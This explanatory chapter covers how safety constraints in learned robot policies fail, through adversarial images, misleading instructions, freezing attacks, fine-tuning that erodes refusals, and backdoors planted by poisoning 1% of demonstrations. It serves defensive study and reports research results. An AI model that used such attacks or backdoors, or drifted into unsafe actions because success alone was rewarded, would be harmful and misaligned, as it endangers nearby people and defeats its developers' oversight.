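### Finding the boundary of a learned policy

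A fixed rule stores its limit separately from the readings it checks against that limit. The running agent cannot change the limit, so false readings can make the rule give the wrong result but cannot change the rule. People can still change the rule between runs, as Knight Capital's programmers did by accident when they moved the Power Peg counter.

A learned policy's weights also stay the same while it runs, but none of them stores the number 40 cm. The policy computes each movement from the whole image and the whole instruction. Its caution around hands is mixed in with its ability to recognise cups and follow instructions. Engineers can find its boundary only by experiment, such as by moving a dummy hand closer in small steps and noting where the arm stops.

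Suppose the arm stops at 40 cm, but after the engineers change the tablecloth or reword the instruction, it stops at 20 cm. The weights are the same and the camera shows the hand as clearly as before, but the *effective boundary* has moved. The effective boundary is the limit on the quantity that matters for safety, measured while all other inputs stay fixed.

The policy's limit on distance now depends on the tablecloth, even though the policy is still the same function of all its inputs. This matters because safety requirements are about hands and distances, and nobody can write one as a list of acceptable images and sentences.

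### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a constraint acting on false input injured more than 100 of the 315 people aboard Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs what happened.

The constraint limited the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's flight computers therefore push the nose down when the angle passes a limit, and the pilots cannot override the computers while this is happening.

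Three units measured the angle, and one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. To catch such errors, they compared both units with the median of the three readings. If either differed too much, they ignored new readings for 1.2 s and used the last good value instead. If a unit stayed wrong for more than 1 s, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.

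Airbus considered 1.2 s the longest time for which the aircraft could safely rely on an old value. When the wait ended, the computers therefore accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3. About two minutes after the spikes began, this led to the accident:

1. A spike from unit 1 started the 1.2 s wait. It lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
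2. Another spike was present when the wait ended. Unit 1 gave 50.6°, while unit 2 gave about 2.3°, which was correct.
3. The computers averaged the two and got 26°.
4. Two separate protections against a high angle responded. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, by 4°, and the other added 6°.

For about 1.8 s the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 690 feet (210 m), and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

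The limit on the angle of attack did not change before, during or after the accident, but one of the three units gave a wrong reading. The median of the three readings would have stayed close to 2.3°, and the computers used the median for most other measurements. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong even if the sensor on the left is correct.

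In December 1991, an earlier version of the software had rejected the one correct unit during a test flight of an A340, which shared the A330's flight control design. Airbus added the 1.2 s wait as part of the fix, so the flaw that caused the accident came from a safeguard against false data. Airbus's safety analysts had foreseen a pitch-down that pilots could not counteract. They found only one way it could happen, with two units failing at once, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

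The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate that the certification rules allowed for harm of this severity. Airbus then redesigned the calculation. According to ATSB (2011), false data from any one of the three units can no longer affect it.

### Borderline cases

Deception is harder to tell from alteration when one component sets another's limits. In the earlier kettle example, if the slow supervisor misclassifies a full kettle as empty, the fast filter keeps 5 cm from any hand instead of 40 cm. This alters the filter's constraint, because the filter has the correct position of the hand but the wrong limit. It could be mistaken for deception because the filter's code is intact.

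A learned detector that supplies only positions can deceive the filter but can't change its limits. If it places a hand at 60 cm when the hand is at 30 cm, the filter still enforces its 40 cm limit, but it applies that limit to the wrong position. Engineers can therefore use learned perception without letting it change the limits, as long as the limits come from another source. If a learned supervisor must set the limits, engineers can add a minimum that it cannot lower, such as 15 cm for any hand.

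Some fixed rules turn off in response to a reading. The A330's computers dropped one of the two protections if the angle they had calculated was above 30° or below −10°, because an angle outside that range was unreliable. A false value of 35° would therefore have removed that protection. This would have been another deception rather than a change to the constraint, because Airbus had written the switch into the rule. Engineers could have predicted the effect from the code.

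An image deceives the policy when it no longer contains the information that the constraint needs. For example, a covered lens hides the hand, so no policy could find it. A change too faint for a person to notice leaves the hand visible, so if the arm now moves closer to it, the constraint has changed. Blur can do either, depending on how severe it is.

It can also be unclear whether an instruction has deceived a constraint or changed it. In Barez's tests, film dialogue stopped the robots from objecting to violence. The script gave false information about the purpose of the action but none about the person in front of the robot or the effect of a blow, so it had changed the robots' constraint rather than deceived it.

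### How tiny changes add up

The spike on Flight 72 was about 48°, but a learned policy can respond to changes that nobody would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose that part of a network takes 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness of every point in a 100-by-100 image. It multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every input shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

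10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

Suppose the arm stops when the total is above 0, and a nearby hand brings the total to 0.6. The shift lowers it to −0.4, so the arm keeps moving, even though each point in the image has changed by only 1% of its range.

Random changes have less effect because most of them cancel out. If each input shifts by 0.01 up or down at random, the total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. A policy can therefore pass every test with ordinary camera noise and still be sensitive to changes that all move the total in the same direction.

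This account treats the network as one large sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like one for the argument to apply, because designers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Later work has refined the explanation and added others. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the sensitivity of common networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to it. Going from 10,000 inputs to the 150,528 of a typical colour image would then make a network about 4 times as sensitive, not 15 times.

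Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others that share its dimensions. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that this is at least one cause of the sensitivity. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

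In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the shape of the set of all images that a network assigns to a category, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For small colour images made up of 3,072 numbers, a standard network's set extended in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one category vary in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

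Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those with smaller sets resisted changes better, though even the most robust were far from human perception. These networks classified images and did not control robots. If the set of inputs that a VLA treats as a clear path has a similar shape, a small change would be enough to make it treat many blocked paths as clear.

Training on altered images helps and adds no delay when the agent runs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that such training works by making the network stop using fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack together. It also describes the origin of the problem as an open area of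 research.

### Disturbed inputs in running VLAs

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three kinds of input that can mislead a running VLA: camera images, language, and readings of the robot's own position and joints. (Corrupted training data is a separate problem because it acts before the robot runs.) In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all three, along with faults in carrying out commands and changes to the scene. They ran seven VLAs on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 22 disturbances at three strengths, for 93,800 runs in all.

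The models completed 79% to 97% of the tasks without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. The table shows how much of the original success rate remained under five of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the view blocked | 32.7% | 22.8% | 44.2% |
| Errors in the measured position of the robot's hand | 39.1% | 29.3% | 50.7% |
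| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3% | 68.6% |
| Commands carried out late | 47.7% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4% | 71.7% |

Blocked views and wrong positions remove or falsify information that the policy needs, and they hurt every model badly. Distracting text leaves the scene, the goal and the images unchanged. Two models almost never succeeded when it was added, even at the mildest strength, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their success. Extreme sensitivity to wording is therefore a weakness of only some models.

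These figures measure task completion, which is a poor guide to whether a constraint still holds. A robot that stops safely counts as a failure, and one that knocks something over on the way to its goal can count as a success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes successful runs in which the arm briefly pushed too hard or moved an object unrelated to the task.

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compares how three VLAs moved with and without disturbances, using only successful runs. In one run with a changed camera angle, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still completed the task. In some cases, two models had similar success rates under the same disturbance but moved very differently.

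Tayal and Nambi directly measured the safety of SafeVLA, which was trained with a penalty on average cost, and their own ShieldVLA, which learned from a safety critic. They kept the weights fixed and changed the colours, the lighting or both in three simulated environments. The table gives the average safety cost per run.

| Environment | Policy | Undisturbed | New colours | New lighting | Both |
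|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot | SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| | ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Household robot reaching a place | SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| | ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Household robot fetching an object | SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
| | ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

An obstacle's colour does not affect how solid it is, so if a policy's cost rises when only the colours change, its constraint has been altered. SafeVLA's cost on the wheeled robot rose by about 55%, but its share of safe successes fell only from 34% to 29%, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the change.

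ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to its critic, which they say becomes more cautious when images are unfamiliar and so steers the policy towards recovery sooner. But the critic is used only during training, so it cannot have steered the policy in these tests. The policy may instead have learned to keep a wider margin, but the experiment does not test this. New colours and dim light are also ordinary changes, and as the arithmetic above shows, a policy can tolerate those and still fail when many small changes all push in the same direction.

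### Images that make a robot stop responding

An input can also move the boundary in the cautious direction, until the robot does nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether slightly altered images could make a vision-language-action model (VLA) stop acting and ignore its instructions. They used three VLAs and four sets of simulated tasks, and changed each pixel by at most 1.6% of its range.

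| Model | Stopped by random noise | Stopped by altered images |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 59.8% |

The altered images worked in 76.2% of cases on average, and a single image could work with many different instructions. The study assumed full access to each model's weights, which an outsider would not have for a privately held model. The models were also older than most of those Chen and colleagues tested.

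Stopping is the usual fallback for a robot arm, so a filter that checks each movement for collisions would not normally block it. Wang and colleagues point out that people could mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished or is on standby. As with any false intervention, the harm depends on the task. Freezing wastes time when the arm is sorting parts, but may injure the patient during surgery.

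A timer can detect a frozen robot. Lee's drone filter, for example, takes over when the drone stops making progress. The timer has to be longer than any normal pause, or it will raise false alarms when the robot waits for a person to move. If normal pauses last up to 10 s, a frozen robot can go unnoticed for at least that long.

### Independent sensors

The standard defence against deception is to measure the same thing more than once. Suppose each of a car's sensors misses 1% of obstacles and falsely detects one in 1% of clear scenes, and that the sensors' errors are independent. The car's overall error rates then depend on how it combines the readings.

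| The car brakes when an obstacle is detected by | Real obstacles missed | Clear scenes in which it brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, engineers have to choose between more false interventions and more missed obstacles. A third sensor reduces both but requires more equipment. The car also can't react until two of the three sensors have detected the obstacle.

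The calculation fails if the sensors go wrong together, as two did on the A340 test flight in 1991. The five networks in the learned safeguard on Lee's drone are not independent either, because they receive the same picture. Adding sensors helps repair an altered constraint only if they feed a separate rule or filter. Simply connecting another camera to the VLA gives it more inputs to be sensitive to.

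### Plausibility checks

A *plausibility check* rejects readings that are physically unlikely. The A330's computers sampled the angle of attack every 40 ms. A jump from 2.3° to 50.6° between two samples would mean a change of about 1,200° a second, far faster than an airliner can manage. The ATSB names several checks that would have prevented the accident or made it less severe, including limits on each reading's range and rate of change, and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch.

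Such checks delay the response when the danger is real. Below 500 feet, one of the A330's protections acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for 2 s. The computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than 1 s, so spikes from one unit could not trigger this protection near the ground. But the protection would also wait 2 s if the aircraft really was close to stalling. The radar drone that dodges balls has far less time to spare. If it waited another 0.1 s to confirm a detection, a ball at 14.6 m/s would come 1.5 m closer.

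A check can also reject correct data or accept a false reading that changes slowly enough. The ATSB adds that each extra feature uses computing resources and can introduce new design errors. Airbus's 1.2 s wait is an example. The ATSB recommends testing a safety-critical calculation with different input values in each of its modes, and especially as it switches between them.

### Filters that do not receive the instruction

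A separate filter can block a dangerous movement without correcting the policy that proposed it. If the filter never receives the instruction, no wording can change its limits. Lee's filter, for example, uses only the proposed command, the depth camera and the drone's own motion. If distracting text made a VLA steer an arm towards someone's hand, a filter of this kind would slow the arm just as it would without the text. Like AEGIS, it would add very little delay.

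A filter that does not use the instruction given to a robot arm makes more false interventions, because it cannot distinguish an arm that is about to hit a hand from one that is passing someone a cup. AEGIS prevents this by using the instruction to choose what the arm must avoid, but a misleading instruction could make it protect the wrong object.

Engineers can compromise by letting the instruction affect only some limits. For example, the filter could always limit the arm to 0.1 m/s within 40 cm of a hand, and let the instruction determine only which objects the arm may touch. The arm could still hand over a cup, but the last 40 cm would take at least 4 s.

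RoboRisk's results with planted notes suggest that large models may be better at ignoring misleading text on their own. But those planners controlled an arm that could wait while they deliberated, and a fast policy doesn't have that time. A defence that delays a policy's commands can also do damage. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every model performed better when commands were dropped than when they arrived late.

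### Certified bounds

Tests can show only that the changes someone tried did not fool a network. Salvatore and colleagues note that measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness, because a stronger method may find a harmful change that earlier ones missed. A *certified bound* is a proof that no change up to a stated size can move the output by more than a stated amount.

For the network with 10,000 inputs, the multiplication itself proves that the total cannot move by more than 1 if no input shifts by more than 0.01. A hand that normally brings the total to 1.5 is therefore certain to stop the arm, but one that normally brings it to 0.6 is not. To be sure of stopping for every hand that would normally bring the total above 0, the arm has to stop whenever the total is above −1. If harmless scenes have totals spread evenly between −5 and 0, the arm will then stop unnecessarily in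 a fifth of them.

Bounds for deep networks are usually looser. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the simplest bound allows the change to grow by a factor of 1,024, even if it never grows by more than a factor of 20 in practice. A looser bound requires a wider margin, which causes more false interventions. With Lee's 3-billion-parameter model, computing the bound for each new image would also add at least 59 ms, even if it needed only one more pass through the model.

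Even if the error in each command is bounded, the errors can add up and take the robot off course. If each command can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, the robot can be half a metre off course after 10 s. By then its camera shows a different scene than it otherwise would have, and later commands depend on that scene. Li and colleagues list certified robustness over a robot's whole path as an open problem.

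Engineers can more easily use an error bound when it applies to a detector that supplies positions to a filter. If they can prove that changing each pixel by up to 1% never shifts the measured position of a hand by more than 5 cm, the filter can enforce a distance of 45 cm instead of 40. The proof doesn't cover larger changes. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels by far more than 1%, so the engineers would still have to test the detector with different tablecloths.

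## How later training changes a learned constraint

A policy's weights stay the same while the robot runs, but developers change them between runs by *fine-tuning* the policy, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data. They do this to teach it another task or correct its mistakes. The same weights hold the policy's constraints, so fine-tuning can unintentionally alter a constraint.

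### Why a constraint can disappear

Each step of training moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces an error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. Li and colleagues define the error of these models by how well the policy reproduces the expert's actions, with no term for safety.

Suppose that a very simple policy has two parameters, a and b, and sets an arm's speed in metres per second by the formula

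speed = a + b × h,

where h is 1 if a hand is nearby and 0 otherwise. The limit near a hand is 0.2 m/s. After safety training, a is 0.5 and b is −0.4, so the arm moves at 0.5 m/s when nobody is near and at 0.1 m/s near a hand.

A new job requires the arm to move at 0.8 m/s, and the developers record demonstrations with nobody near it. In every recording h is 0, so the task error is (a − 0.8)². Training raises a to 0.8 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect on the error. The arm now passes a hand at 0.4 m/s, twice the limit.

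None of the demonstrations was unsafe, and b, the parameter that slowed the arm near hands, never changed. The constraint failed because it depended on a + b, and training changed a. If the new job had required 0.55 m/s, the arm would have passed a hand at 0.15 m/s, and the constraint would have held only because the job happened to require a low enough speed.

A constraint can also survive later training because breaking it interferes with the task. In the *SafeDojo* tests with an obstacle close to the target, the starting policy had a collision in 25% of the tasks it completed, even though it had learned from collision-free demonstrations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success left this share almost unchanged, at 26%. Collisions in these tasks can block the arm or knock the target away, so the policy had little to gain from them. Training with a safety cost reduced the share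 to 17%.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Researchers first studied this problem in chatbots, finding in 2023 and 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a chatbot answer dangerous requests it had previously refused. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to damage to a mechanism on the network's output side that produces them, which would also explain why developers can restore them. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the model still refused after training on ordinary harmless data, but not when the harmless examples trained it against its own tendency to refuse. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training that better survives later fine-tuning.

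In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of robot tasks that require nearly the same movements but differ in danger, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned the VLA π0 on safe demonstrations only, then tested it on a real arm with harmless stand-ins for the hazards. They also trained a version with an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm approaches the objects and then withdraws. They ran 100 trials per instruction.

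| Task | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Safe version, with refusal training | Dangerous version, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
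| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The safe demonstrations taught the arm skills that it also used in dangerous settings. In simulation, four vision-language-action models improved at the dangerous tasks as they improved at the safe ones. Completion rates understate the danger. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks, but in 61% it reached the point just before the harm became irreversible.

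The developers had not trained these VLAs to refuse, so this experiment does not show a policy losing a learned refusal. But the VLAs may have lost some relevant knowledge. VLAs start from vision-language models, and one such model, used as a separate judge, recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the tests. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on actions may suppress this knowledge or leave it unused. Hancock, Wu and colleagues note in *Actions as Language* (2025) that learning robot actions often weakens a model's reasoning and understanding. They reduce this loss by describing the actions in words and changing the original model as little as possible.

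*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured the loss of a learned constraint directly, though in a small grid world. An agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained on a second lake with the holes in different places. After the second round of training, the share of its runs on the first lake that were safe fell from 100% to 10%. The agent still chose a safe move in 88% of the positions where a wrong move was possible, but one wrong move is enough to end a run in a hole.

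### Corrupted demonstrations

Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a fault that ordinary use never reveals because it appears only when the policy receives a particular cue, such as a certain object in the scene.

The simple policy shows why this is possible. Suppose it has a third term, c × q, where q is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise. Clean demonstrations never contain the cue, so they have no effect on c. A few corrupted demonstrations can therefore set c without changing how the arm behaves when the cue is absent, and further training on clean data does not correct it. In a real network the parameters overlap, so clean training might weaken a backdoor by accident, but reducing the task error does not require removing it.

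In a simulated test, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrupted 1% of the training data for a vision-language-action (VLA) model so that a cue would trigger a planted behaviour (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*). When the cue appeared, the robot carried out that behaviour in 86.4% of attempts. Its success rate on normal tasks was 95.2%, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

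Inspecting the data by hand is also unreliable. In a set of 1,000 demonstrations, 1% is ten. A reviewer who watches 100 chosen at random has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them, and still has to recognise that something is wrong with it. Larger collections are harder to check. Li and colleagues describe one that combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and warn that developers often use unvetted sources.

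### Learning from a deployed fleet

Some developers now keep training their robots after deployment. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a cycle in which robots record their attempts at tasks, developers combine these recordings with older data to update the shared policy, and the robots then collect more data with the new version. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the idea to 96 robots. People label the outcome of each attempt, and the developers train the policy to succeed at its tasks.

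A success label records that the robot finished its task, but not how. If a robot finishes more often when it passes slightly too close to people, its risky attempts are labelled successes more often than its careful ones. Training then makes close passes more common, so the next round of data contains more of them. The update also spreads the behaviour to robots that have never passed close to anyone.

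In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) observed a learned constraint fail during further training on one real robot arm. The policy had learned in simulation to reach four targets without turning two of the arm's joints past a safety limit. The researchers then trained it on the real arm, one target at a time. When they rewarded only closeness to the target, the arm learned to speed up, overshot and hit the limits, and further training did not correct this. When they kept the safety cost during training, the arm stayed within its average cost limit, but it moved more slowly and sometimes avoided targets close to a joint limit.

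In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences of changes in simulation. One robot had to walk below a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored its legs. A robot arm had to do various jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. The table compares four training methods.

| Training method | Safety cost, walking robot | Safety cost, arm with mug | Jobs completed by the arm |
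|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| Reward only, with protection for important weights | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Limit on safety cost | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Safety penalty in the reward, with protection for important weights | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

In the walking robot's plotted training runs, violations rose at the start of each new phase, even though the speed limit had not changed. The arm trained with a cost limit also tipped the mug more often when it returned to a job it had done before. The arm's figures are less reliable than the walking robot's because its costs varied widely between jobs and runs.

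These experiments involved one real or simulated robot at a time. *SOP* (2026), which presents a system for training whole fleets, lists learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question.

### Keeping the safety cost in every update

The most direct remedy is to include the constraint in the error that every update reduces. For the two-parameter policy, the developers could add a penalty for exceeding the limit near a hand:

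error = (a − 0.8)² + max(0, a + b − 0.2)².

Training now raises a to 0.8 and lowers b to −0.6, so the arm does the new job at full speed and passes a hand at 0.2 m/s. The developers need data that includes hands to calculate the penalty, even if the new job never involves them.

The penalty makes the final policy safe, but not every intermediate policy. If training proceeds in small steps, the speed near a hand rises to about 0.25 m/s before it settles back to the limit. This does not matter in a simulator, but a robot that learns while it works could hit someone while its speed is above the limit.

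If the new demonstrations break the limit, the penalty produces a compromise. For example, if they show the arm passing hands at 0.4 m/s and the two errors count equally, the arm learns to pass hands at 0.3 m/s.

A penalty's effect also depends on where developers put it. For a running robot with a speed limit, Coursey and colleagues subtracted the safety cost from the reward and got a total cost of 393. When they added the same penalty to the training error instead, the cost was 6,423, the same as with no penalty. Developers can't tell from the update whether a penalty worked, so they have to measure its effect.

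### Protecting the weights

Developers can also *freeze* part of a network so that fine-tuning cannot change it. In the two-parameter policy, however, freezing b has no effect because fine-tuning did not change b anyway, and freezing a prevents the arm from learning the new job.

A softer method estimates how much each weight mattered to the old behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. In the frozen lake, it raised the share of runs that stayed safe on the first lake from 10% to 60%. It did not prevent violations on Josifovski and colleagues' real arm or on the walking robot when the developers left out the safety cost. The method protects whatever the policy did before, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

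Anisimov and colleagues replace the penalty with limits on the weights. They calculate a range for each weight and prove that the agent chooses only safe moves on the old task while all the weights are within their ranges. After each training step, the software moves any weight outside its range back to the edge. With this method, all runs on the first lake remained safe, and the agent still learned to cross the second.

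For the two-parameter policy, one such region lets a and b each move by 0.05 in either direction. The highest possible speed near a hand is then 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2 m/s. But the region excludes a = 0.8 and b = −0.6, which are also safe and are the values needed for the new job. The method also requires a complete list of the situations in which a wrong action is possible. Developers can write such a list for a small grid, but not for a robot that uses a camera in people's homes.

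### Testing after every update

Safety costs and protected weights make a constraint less likely to change, but developers still have to repeat their safety tests to find out whether it has. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve through their own experience, recommends testing under both the old and the new conditions, because a policy can become unsafe while still performing its task well.

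Some tests also have to start partway through a forbidden task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that did not complete a forbidden task from the beginning but did so when they took over halfway through, with the object already in the robot's hand. Testers would miss this failure if they always started with the robot's hand empty. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, developers should test the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because an update can also make those components unsuitable.

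Thorough testing becomes impractical as the number of tasks and settings grows. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, 96 robots can finish in about half an hour. Repeating this for 100 tasks in each of ten kinds of room would take the same fleet about three weeks of continuous running, so developers who update the policy every week could not finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

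Developers can find the remaining faults by monitoring robots in use, but only after the faults have entered service. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the company's robotaxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

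Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, after violations had increased, and Waymo finished updating its 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. The cars received 12 citations but hit nobody.

The problem continued after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after November 2025, and that the regulator is now examining whether the update was adequate. At least one incident had a different cause. According to a preliminary account by US accident investigators (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026), a car in Austin stopped correctly in January and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with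 active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past.

Testing detects a changed constraint only in the situations that people test, and it prevents harm only if they finish the tests before releasing the update.

### A filter outside the network

A filter with no learned parts keeps its limits however much the policy changes. If the filter caps the arm's speed at 0.2 m/s near a hand, the arm stays within that limit whether a is 0.5 or 0.8. It also does so when a backdoor causes the movement, provided the filter's sensors work. This is the only one of the four remedies that can prevent harm from a change nobody has noticed.

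The filter has a cost, however. In the *SafeDojo* tests, adding the AEGIS filter to the starting policy reduced the share of completed tasks that involved a collision from 25% to 12%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 52% to 32%. (AEGIS relies on learned models, but retraining the policy does not change them.)

Anisimov and colleagues warn that a filter may also mask the loss of a constraint, since the robot continues to behave safely while its policy gets worse. Engineers can detect this by recording every intervention the filter makes. If it corrected 2 movements in 1,000 before an update and corrects 20 in 1,000 afterwards, the policy has probably got worse.

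An update can also make the filter's assumptions false. A filter designed for an arm that carries at most 1 kg may allow too little stopping distance after the policy learns to lift 5 kg. A filter that measures only distance and speed cannot prevent a robot from gently handing a knife to a baby. Developers have to rely on training, tests or a second learned model to prevent that kind of harm. The judge in *HazardArena* caught 77% of the dangerous cases on average, but none of those involving property, such as throwing away valuables.

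### People also edit fixed rules

A fixed rule and a trained reflex can both change between runs, but people can read the edit to a rule. If a programmer changes a minimum distance from 40 cm to 20 cm, a standard tool displays the old and new lines side by side, and a colleague can object before the release. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters may change all of them, and nobody can tell from the new numbers that the arm now passes hands at 0.4 m/s. Even with only two parameters, a reviewer who looks only at b can easily miss the change.

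Edits to readable code can still go wrong. Knight Capital's programmers could read the code they moved in 2005, but they did not work out what the move would do to Power Peg. Waymo's case is harder because the update changed the predictions that an existing feature relied on to move cars out of a bus's way. A reviewer who compared only the old and new versions of the feature could have missed the problem. Engineers therefore have to retest a fixed rule whenever they change a component that supplies its inputs, even if the rule stays the same.
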